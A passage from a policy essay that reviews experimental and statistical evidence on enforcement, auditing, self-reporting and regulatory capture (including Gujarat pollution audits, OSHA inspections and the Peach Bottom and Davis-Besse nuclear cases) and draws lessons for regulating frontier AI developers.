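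Suppose that passing an inspection in the strict group gives a firm a 90 percent chance of getting out. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm in the strict group that cheats forever expects to pay 1,500 in today's terms. If it complies until it gets out and cheats whenever it is in the lenient group, it expects to pay about 877. It therefore complies in the strict group, even though the fine there is too small to make it comply on its own. Economists call this effect leverage, and it depends heavily on the chance of getting out. If passing an inspection gives only a 10 percent chance, the same plan costs about 1,737, and the firm does better to cheat forever.

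Leverage gets some compliance out of weak penalties, but far from full compliance. This firm still cheats whenever it is in the lenient group, which is about 69 percent of the time in the long run.

### How students responded to leverage

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 undergraduates at Purdue University play the game for money, with a computer as the inspector. Each student made 61 choices under seven combinations of compliance cost and chance of getting out. The table gives the share of choices in which students cheated, excluding a baseline in which complying cost almost nothing. The last column pools the counts for the two groups.

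| Cost of complying | Chance of getting out after passing an inspection | Cheating in lenient group | Cheating in strict group | Cheating overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 73% | 22% | 47% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% | 18% | 59% |
| 200 | 10% | 86% | 49% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 89% | 37% | 70% |
| 375 | 10% | 90% | 81% | 83% |
| 375 | 90% | 93% | 64% | 81% |

Students in the strict group cheated less when they had a better chance of getting out, as Harrington's theory predicts. But when complying cost 100 or 200, the better chance increased cheating overall, because more students returned to the lenient group, where nearly all of them cheated. The sequences averaged only about nine rounds, so the overall figures partly reflect which group students started in. Even so, they suggest that quick forgiveness, which Scholz recommended, works badly if the agency hardly checks the firms it has forgiven.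 An AI agency would therefore need to keep testing developers at the base of the pyramid.

The students also didn't switch abruptly from complying to cheating when cheating became slightly more profitable. They made more mistakes when mistakes cost them little, and Cason and Gangadharan found no sign that dislike of risk explained the pattern. A penalty that only just satisfies the honesty condition would probably leave a lot of concealment, so an agency should set penalties well above that threshold.

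In *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (2004), Clark, Friesen and Muller compared Harrington's scheme with random audits and with an alternative designed by Friesen. Friesen's scheme has no inspections in the lenient group and moves firms into the strict group at random, whatever they have done. Neither scheme was better on every measure. Friesen's needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's rules, students complied 12 percent of the time in the lenient group and 75 percent in the strict one. The most similar treatment in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment produced rates of 11 and 63 percent, although their instructions used words like "violate" and Clark and colleagues used neutral labels.

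An agency with five developers can inspect all of them, so saving inspections matters less. A bigger obstacle is that Harrington assumed that all firms were identical and that the agency knew their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the result may not hold when the agency doesn't know those costs. An AI agency often wouldn't know them, because only the developer knows what a two-month delay would cost in the middle of a race.

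In theory, adding a third group for habitual offenders, from which no firm can return, greatly reduces violations. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes fail an honest firm by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. This is a further argument against permanently blacklisting developers.

Auditing past conduct may be more promising. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment by Alm and colleagues on tax audits, in which catching a cheat led to audits of either later rounds or earlier ones. Auditing later rounds produced less compliance, because people could cheat until they were caught and then behave for two rounds. Pollution inspectors usually can't measure last year's smoke, but an AI agency could examine old test logs and saved copies of models if the law had required developers to keep them.

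*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of Harrington's puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some areas to get more compliance in others. An AI regulator might, for example, overlook late paperwork from a developer that gives it full access to dangerous-capability tests. This could leave the public better off, but an outsider who saw only the leniency about paperwork might reasonably suspect capture.

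### Abbink's bribery game

In the laboratory tests of leverage, a computer did the inspecting, so participants had no official to win over. Klaus Abbink had a person play the official to test whether rotating officials reduces bribery. The study first appeared as a working paper, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999), and then as a journal article, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer an official up to nine tokens, and the experimenters tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between a neutral decision, which gave each player 36 tokens, and a favor, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three from each of the other 16 people in the session. The favor therefore gained the pair 14 tokens and cost the others 48 in total. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players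 would lose all their earnings. The instructions did not mention bribery.

An official who cares only about money, and who won't knowingly meet the same firm again, should keep the bribe and make the neutral decision, since the favor costs six tokens. A firm that expects this should offer nothing. If the same pair stays together, the official may do the favor in the hope of another bribe next round.

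Abbink compared 36 people who played in fixed pairs with 54 people, mostly students, whose partners changed at random every round. Reshuffling cut the average offer from 2.93 tokens to 1.65, and the share of rounds in which officials did the favor from 43 percent to 14 percent. Even when bribes were of similar size, officials were less likely to do the favor if partners were reshuffled. The fixed-pair data came from an earlier experiment by Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. But the software and instructions were nearly identical, and the effect on favors is large.

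Later experiments support the result for officials more clearly than for firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries returned favors less often when they faced strangers, and that German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favors. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

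Rotation would probably do less in a small AI agency than it did in Abbink's Bonn experiment. Abbink did not tell the players that they rotated among only three possible partners, and wanted them to think the pool was larger. Officials who rotate among five developers will know they are likely to see each company again. A developer can also reward the whole team, for instance with quick answers and pleasant meetings, so that each new official benefits from the start.

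Abbink's game also had no honest reporting, so it doesn't show whether rotation would damage useful cooperation. The nearest evidence comes from games in which players pay into a common fund. Abbink summarizes several studies in which fixed groups contributed more than changing ones, and others that found no difference or the reverse. These mixed results are mildly encouraging for rotation, because they suggest that ordinary cooperation may depend less on familiar partners than bribery does. Abbink's design also leaves out the training costs and lost expertise that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. An agency would have to weigh these against the reduction in favors.

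### Who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the most useful experiment for AI, a field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court there had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

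The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also based pay on accuracy, giving 52,500 rupees to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

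Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit. Most of the auditors' figures were just below it, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules reduced this by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The problem was therefore mostly how plants hired and paid auditors, rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

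Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a firm's certificate for false reports. But the regulator thought the audits were worthless and barely read them. Designers of audits for AI developers should take seriously that a rotation limit and a threat of disqualification did very little while the company still picked and paid the auditor.

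Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though part of this estimate is due to a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's behavior probably explains this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports seem to have changed behavior mainly at plants that had good reason to fear a severe sanction. This fits the theory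 of the enforcement pyramid well, but it is discouraging for an AI agency that nobody expects to use its top sanction.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also think longer assignments might suit settings where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, as is probably true of evaluating a frontier model. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and random assignment is harder when only a few evaluators are capable of the work.

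The Gujarat bonus rewarded the auditors, but an agency could also reward developers that turn out to have been honest. Henderson tested such rewards online in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*. A small chance of a large reward reduced cheating when combined with punishment, while small rewards had no effect or increased cheating. If this carries over to companies, a letter of thanks for a self-report would achieve little, and an agency would do better to offer something valuable, such as a faster review of the next model.

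### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

Inspecting plants more often had less effect than changing how auditors worked. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that ran alongside the audit reform. The experiment doubled the inspection rate at some Gujarat plants and required the extra visits to be random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

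Duflo and colleagues then used the results to estimate a model of how the regulator picks its targets. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations with the model, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model being right.

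Still, the Gujarat result is evidence against trying to prevent capture by removing officials' discretion, as Ralph Nader's associates wanted to do in drug regulation. Officials in Gujarat had poor information about pollution but used it well. An agency with five developers would hardly need to choose which to inspect, but it would have to choose which models, teams and test results to examine inside each company, and might face the same trade-off. A sensible compromise would be to let officials choose most of their targets and pick the rest at random, so that an official friendly to the company couldn't exempt a whole area of it from inspection.

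### Experimenting on very few firms

The Gujarat experiment assigned plants to the new rules at random, so we can be confident that the rules caused the improvement in reporting. It is much less clear that they would improve reporting by a frontier developer. The plants in the sample had less than about $2 million of capital each, and the students in the laboratory were playing for small sums. The students also decided alone, whereas in a company the engineer who finds a fault may not be the person who decides whether to report it, and that person may have lawyers, investors and a release date to consider.

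Researchers can also run these games with language models acting as the developer and the regulator. Repeating a game thousands of times with different penalties is inexpensive and could be a good way to find loopholes in a proposed scheme. But the results show very little about real firms. A simulated developer has no investors and nothing to lose, and a change in the prompt may change its choices. The models were probably also trained on a lot of writing about tit-for-tat and regulation, so a model that cooperates with a strict but forgiving regulator may only be reproducing the theory being tested.

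An experiment on the developers themselves would have too few subjects. Suppose an agency randomly chose two of five developers for a new reporting rule, and those two turned out to be the most honest of the five. There are ten ways to choose two firms from five, so this would happen by chance one time in ten even if the rule did nothing. However strong the rule's effect, the experiment could not produce much more convincing evidence than that.

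The agency could learn more by experimenting inside each company. If five developers each submitted 40 test results a year, outside evaluators could repeat a random 20 percent of them, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and get 40 comparisons. The agency could also announce that it will recheck some kinds of test more often than others, and see whether those results become more accurate. Rechecking wouldn't catch a developer that avoided running a test. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspected that these included especially dirty plants.

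## Statistical studies of cooperative enforcement and self-reporting

Inspectors mostly go where they expect trouble, so the workplaces they visit most often tend to have the most accidents. A careless comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces would therefore make inspections appear to cause injuries. Researchers can also wrongly credit inspectors with an improvement if the inspectors arrive after an unusually bad year, because the next year will probably be better whatever they do. Studies of real companies have far larger samples than the laboratory experiments did, but agencies hardly ever assign inspections at random, so researchers have to correct for both problems.

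### Small fines and factory injuries

Gray and Scholz (1989), in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, followed 6,842 American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. They combined injury counts from a government survey of employers with inspection records from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They analyzed the yearly change in each plant's injuries, so that inspections wouldn't look ineffective just because the inspected plants had always been dangerous. They also estimated that about 94 percent of any unexplained rise or fall in injuries disappeared within three years, so an inspection made in an unusually bad year could easily have seemed effective even if it changed nothing.

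After allowing for this, Gray and Scholz estimated that 10 percent more inspections with penalties would reduce injuries causing lost workdays by 1.6 percent, while raising the average penalty by 10 percent would reduce them by only 0.9 percent. The penalties were very small, averaging $380 per penalized inspection in 1983. A later version, *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (Scholz and Gray, 1990), lowered the estimate to about 1 percent fewer injuries for 10 percent more enforcement.

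Only about a twelfth of the 1.6 percent came from the direct effect on penalized plants. The rest came from plants responding to the penalties they could expect, given their industry and record. Still, the 1989 estimates imply that two years after a penalty, a plant had about 12 percent fewer injuries than it would otherwise have had.

It's odd that a fine of a few hundred dollars would lead to fewer injuries, since a purely calculating firm would already have allowed for the risk. Gray and Scholz think that managers deal with whichever problem is most out of control, and that a penalty makes safety a higher priority. Inspections without a penalty had a much weaker link to later injuries. This favors the middle of the enforcement pyramid, where sanctions are modest and an agency can use them often. For a frontier developer, the equivalent of a $380 fine would be any formal step that brings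 a fault to senior management's attention.

For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small Australian nursing homes and compared their expectations with both self-reported and officially recorded compliance. Executives who thought the regulator would detect violations complied somewhat better, but neither the expected likelihood of a sanction nor its severity made a difference. The regulator had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the study doesn't show how the executives would have responded to much harsher ones.

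The honesty condition multiplies the chance of detection by the cost of strict treatment, so doubling either should have the same effect. Both studies suggest that real managers give more weight to how often firms get caught than to how much it costs them. If so, an AI agency should spend on finding concealed faults before it asks for larger fines.

The factory research relied on injury counts from employers, who had a good reason to leave injuries out because OSHA had a policy of ending an inspection early if a plant's own records showed a below-average injury rate. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect worse record-keeping. Gray and Scholz also found that when the expected chance of a penalty rose, injuries rose that year and fell in later years. They called this result troublesome and suspected that their model contained too many overlapping measures of enforcement.

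### Workers' complaints and cooperative states

In *Can Government Facilitate Cooperation*, Scholz and Gray (1997) used the same plants to test whether inspections can work without coercion. Regular inspections reduced injuries only if they led to a penalty, while inspections that began with a worker's complaint reduced injuries with or without one.

Scholz and Gray suggest that managers learn from a complaint that their workers don't trust them, and that the inspection gives the two sides an occasion to agree on what to fix. A simpler possibility is that a worker who complains usually points to a particular hazard, which makes it easier to fix. On either explanation, gentle enforcement worked best where someone inside the firm had already spoken up. An agency regulating AI that protects employees who come forward might therefore find persuasion more effective, as well as have a better chance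 of detecting hidden faults.

There is also some evidence about whole enforcement styles. American states can run their own workplace safety programs in place of the federal one, and some apply the rules more strictly than others. *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (Scholz 1991) found that enforcement reduced injuries more where it was cooperative. Scholz's game predicts this, but the states also differed in many other ways that could affect injuries.

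The people whom the policy was meant to protect opposed it, and Scholz describes them as sabotaging cooperation. They did so partly because cooperative enforcement is hard for outsiders to control. A union can count citations and fines, but it can't easily check whether an inspector who waived a fine got a safer plant in return. Scholz also blames a collective action problem, since workers might all gain if their representatives tolerated some leniency, but any one group could spoil the arrangement by demanding strictness. Tripartism could also leave outsiders unable to check what leniency achieves, since access to the agency's files would reassure a suspicious group only if the files showed what the agency got in exchange.

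Morantz, in *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization*, reached a less favorable conclusion about state enforcement. State inspectors seemed to enforce construction rules less strictly than federal inspectors did, and repeat inspections of the same site or firm significantly reduced later violations only under federal enforcement. This doesn't directly contradict Scholz, who counted injuries rather than violations. Lenient inspectors also write up fewer violations in the first place, which leaves less room for the number to fall. Still, the two findings together make it hard to be confident that a cooperative style improves safety in general.

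### Agencies that don't climb the pyramid

Responsive regulation differs from a cooperative style in that it requires the agency to change its response when the firm changes its behavior. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tested this more directly by asking Australian businesses that had dealt with the competition regulator how the agency had reacted to them, and how they had reacted in turn, at each stage of an investigation. Nielsen and Parker distinguished tit-for-tat from a version of responsive regulation that draws on restorative justice, in which officials treat an offender with respect and try to get it to repair the harm.

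Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit-for-tat was happening. Where it did happen, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved firms' behavior, but none that it improved their attitudes. For the restorative approach, they found clearer evidence of better attitudes but none of better behavior. Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped that one strategy would improve both behavior and attitudes.

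Firms' accounts of an investigation may be inaccurate or self-serving, especially if the firm lost. But the theory depends on what firms perceive. Even if the agency follows the pyramid carefully, better treatment gives a company no reason to be honest if the company doesn't notice it.

*Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation* (Welsh, 2009) examined how Australia's securities regulator used the civil penalties in company law. These penalties would fit well into an enforcement pyramid, but the securities regulator, like the competition regulator, did not follow the theory in practice.

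Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, suggest several reasons why officials don't escalate. Officials may lack the necessary powers or money, fear a political reaction, not know how the firm has responded so far, or lack the evidence for harsher steps. In English fisheries, officials would send a written warning only if they had evidence that would probably stand up in court. A warning, though near the bottom of the pyramid, therefore took nearly as much work as a step near the top. An AI agency could easily have the same problem if its lawyers treated every warning letter as the start of a lawsuit.

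Many agencies adopted the pyramid, even if they rarely follow it. It appealed to officials who wanted autonomy, and Mascini thinks it attracted scholars because it offered a practical way to improve regulation when governments preferred to keep the regulation of business out of politics. In Mascini's view, the drawback was that people reduced Ayres and Braithwaite's book to a diagram and stopped discussing its larger questions about how a democracy should regulate a capitalist economy. For AI, a good enforcement pyramid would not settle how much risk the public should have to accept from a new model, or who should decide.

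### Where escalation may be the wrong response

Baldwin and Black also doubt that agencies should always start at the bottom of the pyramid. If a single failure could be catastrophic, an agency may not have time to try persuasion first and may have to go straight to its harsher powers. This objection applies strongly to the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models, but much less to a late report or a badly designed test. An agency could therefore keep the pyramid for most faults and list in advance the few that lead directly to a restriction.

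The lawyers' complaint about unequal treatment also covers breaches that differ in seriousness. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who points out that a cooperative firm could be punished lightly after causing widespread harm while a stubborn one is punished heavily for something minor. Published guidelines would make treatment more consistent, though Baldwin and Black warn that they can also burden officials with procedure.

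Baldwin and Black also point out that the pyramid assumes a single regulator dealing with a single firm. In England, three kinds of public body shared the enforcement of cattle identification rules. Firms that receive different demands from several agencies may not know which to follow, and can miss a carefully judged warning from one of them. Competitive pressure can also weaken the warning's effect, since many companies respond more to their rivals than to any official.

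Baldwin and Black's alternative, "really responsive" regulation, asks officials to consider not only whether a firm has complied but also the firm's attitudes, the institutions around the agency, how regulatory tools affect each other, how well the agency is performing, and how all of these are changing. They acknowledge the worry that this may be more analysis than agencies can manage. It is at least more realistic for an agency with five firms than for one that has to police fishing at sea. An AI agency would still find it difficult to measure its own performance. Fisheries officials had no way of knowing how many violations they had missed, and an AI agency would be in much the same position with unreleased models.

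Tit-for-tat can also provoke the resistance it is meant to overcome. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, drew on ethnographic studies of compliance to argue that the strategy works best where people support the content of the rule, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with the law about when someone is to blame. Punishing someone who doesn't think they did wrong is more likely to cause resentment than reform. Gezelius offers this as a hypothesis about communities, and it may be less true of a corporation. But a developer's engineers might well resent a sanction for a fault that no available test could have found, and the agency would then lose the goodwill of the people most likely to report the next fault.

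### Who confesses to pollution, and why

The best statistical evidence on self-reports comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which began in 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own checks can report it in writing within 21 days, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The agency then reduces or waives the penalty and gives a loose assurance that it won't recommend prosecution. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or that repeat a recent violation. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003.

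*Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* explains that with the discount, the agency still collects the part of the penalty that reflects what the company gained by breaking the rule. This limit fits Kaplow and Shavell's argument against complete amnesty. It also means companies get the least relief for the violations that saved them the most money.

The violations that companies reported were mostly small. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared them with violations the agency had found through its ordinary enforcement. The self-reported cases were more likely to involve paperwork and less likely to involve emissions. Companies may be better at finding paperwork errors, but we would also expect this pattern if they were willing to report violations only when the consequences were minor. A rising number of self-reports from AI developers would therefore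 be poor evidence of honesty if most of them concerned minor violations such as missed deadlines.

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) investigated whether companies reported their own violations out of goodwill or under pressure. Facilities were more likely to report a violation if the regulator had recently inspected them or taken action against them. This suggests that self-reporting adds to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it, though not every study of the Audit Policy has found the same link. The link may also be partly explained by regulators' tendency to inspect facilities with more violations, since those facilities have more to report.

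Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, then studied how facilities performed after reporting their own violations. They matched 688 self-reporting facilities with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The whole sample contained 19,986 facilities. They compared how often the two groups had accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, before and after the self-reports.

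| Change after a self-report, compared with similar facilities | All facilities | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |

The agency had never promised to reduce inspections for facilities that self-reported. Its official position was that self-policing did not replace inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a self-report implied. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a self-report would reduce suspicion, while another thought that a facility with one mistake probably had others. A former agency lawyer said that colleagues tended to see self-reports as a "red flag". Regulators nevertheless inspected facilities with clean records less often after those facilities self-reported.

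This is some of the clearest evidence that honest reporting can earn better treatment. But facilities with recent violations received no noticeable reward for self-reporting, so a company that had already lost the regulator's trust had little reason to start reporting honestly. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid is supposed to let such companies regain cooperative treatment. The regulators may have been right to withhold the reward, since these facilities showed no clear improvement. Still, an AI agency could promise a developer in this position a specific benefit, such as ending extra inspections after two years of accurate reports.

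Toffel and Short think self-reporting a violation reveals more about a company than adopting a voluntary code of conduct, because the company has to run internal checks and then draw attention to its own offence, which a badly run company may not dare to do. They can't show that the decision to self-report caused the improvement, because a facility might have hired a better manager who both reported the violation and maintained the tanks. A self-report is still a useful sign of good management for a regulator deciding whom to trust, whatever caused the improvement.

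A more serious problem is that facilities also reported their own toxic releases. Those with clean records reported fewer releases, but inspectors also visited them less, so some of the improvement could reflect weaker checks. The journal version, Toffel and Short (2011), offers some reassuring evidence that facilities that confessed also complied better with the law. Even so, the problem is another reason for an AI agency to keep some random inspections of developers it trusts.

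### Sympathetic inspectors and familiar auditors

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) reports a survey of Australian nursing home inspectors in which Makkai and Braithwaite tried to measure regulatory capture. They found three attitudes that people tend to treat as one: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the practical problems homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. An inspector could easily have one of these attitudes without the others.

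Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry were less tough in their attitudes, which was one of three forms of capture. The other two had no such link to past jobs, but were more common among inspectors who hoped to work in the industry later. None of this did much to explain how tough inspectors actually were when they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's career, and that restricting movement between agencies and industry is a mistake.

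That would be a weaker conclusion for AI, where a developer can offer an official far more money than a nursing home could.

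## Nuclear power: industry self-policing in the United States and falsified records in Japan

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than nursing homes do. A few large companies run the plants, the same agency deals with them for decades, and outsiders see little of what happens inside. Companies in both the United States and Japan misled officials who had known them for years. But American officials closed one plant within a week of hearing that its operators slept on duty, while Japanese officials kept quiet for two years about a tip that a company had falsified its inspection records.

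Case histories like these are a biased sample, because accidents and scandals lead to long investigations, while a fault that someone reported and repaired leaves only a short record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly warnings lead to repairs at 19 plants out of 20. Most of the books would be about the twentieth, and their readers might conclude that friendly warnings don't work. We therefore can't use case histories to estimate how often a way of regulating succeeds. They are still useful for showing that a particular failure is possible, and often for establishing the order of events, which helps in working out the cause.

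### How INPO puts pressure on utilities

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. INPO inspected each plant about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. INPO's standards were higher than those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO had no legal power over the utilities and relied on peer pressure.

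INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and its inspectors present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. At a yearly conference, the chief executives also see the ratings of one another's plants, so an executive with a bad rating has to face peers who know about it and could suffer for it. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utilities support INPO because they recognize that what any one of them does affects them all. Rees titled his history of the industry after Three Mile Island *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every reactor in the country. INPO also sends its reports to an insurer that the utilities sponsor.

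The public doesn't see INPO's reports. INPO officials told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and their staff less candid, and that companies would aim to meet only the legal minimum. INPO thus tries to get honesty by keeping outsiders away, which is the opposite of tripartism. NRC inspectors could read the reports at the plant, but they weren't allowed to take copies or base enforcement on them, and until August 1990 they didn't have to read them all.

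Because of this secrecy, the public received fewer safety warnings. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public warning about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC also cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar and more thorough ones. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting INPO's inspections for its own by 1991, but an AI agency short of experts would also be tempted to rely on the industry's inspections.

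Leaked INPO reports for 1992 and 1993 allowed a rare outside check. An anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader compared them with the NRC's public reports and found that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO identified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Some of these shortcomings probably broke no NRC rule, because INPO's standards were higher, and whoever leaked the reports may have picked the worst. Still, nobody chose these plants because they had had an accident, so the comparison avoids the usual bias of case histories.

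Rees regards self-regulation in the American nuclear industry as a surprising success. The industry's safety record improved a great deal, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities, INPO, a strong independent regulator and a change in how the NRC sets priorities. All of these acted at the same time, and no group of American plants operated without INPO to provide a comparison.

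### Peach Bottom and the limits of peer pressure

The best-documented test of INPO's influence is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant operated by Philadelphia Electric. INPO inspectors found clear signs of decline there in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives in person. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant the lowest rating, 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He sent another letter because the executives had been so defensive, and met them privately in April 1986. This account comes from a chronology that Pate later wrote for the company's board and that Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988).

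The NRC also tried persuasion. In June 1986 it criticized the plant's managers in a formal assessment, and that November its chairman met privately with the chief executive. INPO inspectors had just visited again and raised the rating to 4 because some things had improved.

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric, the reactor's manufacturer, to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, but this had no effect, so they went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency's regional office received the information on March 24, 1987, and the agency ordered the plant to shut down on March 31. People the company later interviewed described rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

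INPO had correctly warned for more than two years that supervision of the operators was poor. But its inspectors did not discover that operators were sleeping on shift, and INPO raised the plant's rating five months before the shutdown. People who worked the same shifts discovered the sleeping, which operators are unlikely to do in front of a visiting team.

Even the shutdown didn't immediately change the executives' minds. In September 1987 they told the NRC that the trouble was mainly at the plant, not at head office, and INPO rated the plant a 5 again. When INPO staff presented more problems that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realized the company had just reorganized. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the board and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Both executives left their posts that year. The Los Angeles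 Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fined 33 operators, the first time it had fined individual operators. The NRC let the plant restart after two years.

This is roughly how the enforcement pyramid is supposed to work. Peer pressure may have been enough for most utilities, and we wouldn't hear about the cases where it worked. It wasn't enough for executives who didn't accept that anything was wrong. INPO's criticism had far more influence once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

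Pate also thought the company was responding badly to the NRC's criticism. It had added so many committees and outside reviewers to watch the plant that its ordinary managers were likely to feel less responsible for safety. An AI developer under pressure could make the same mistake, because a new oversight board is easier to show to an agency than a change in how managers behave.

### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse missed

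The NRC also keeps its own inspectors permanently at every operating plant. Advocates of stationing officials at AI companies often cite these resident inspectors as a model. The NRC moves each inspector to another post after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the company. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had two resident inspectors while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor, and their presence didn't prevent the damage.

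The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor was six inches of steel, with 69 tubes passing through it. The cooling water inside contained boric acid, which can corrode steel if it leaks. In spring 2001 inspectors at another plant found large cracks in similar tubes. That August the NRC asked the operators of such reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

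FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that its earlier inspections showed the reactor was safe. According to the Justice Department's *FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company later admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements. The indictment alleged that two employees and a contractor had reported inspections of parts of the lid that could not be inspected and cleaning procedures that had not been finished. It also charged that two of them gave the NRC photographs with misleading captions.

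NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but then agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that a wish to spare the company money had largely driven the delay, and that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected both findings on behalf of the commission. He replied that the expert staff had unanimously judged the risk from cracked tubes acceptable, and that the cracks turned out to be the size and type they had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticize the decision because of corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about.

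Meserve was right to object to hindsight, but some of the criticism concerns things the NRC's staff could have known in 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to close a plant and didn't explain its reasons for more than a year. The NRC's risk estimate also included no analysis of uncertainty, and it was still above the level the agency generally accepted.

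In March 2002 workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure water inside, and the lining had begun to bulge. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

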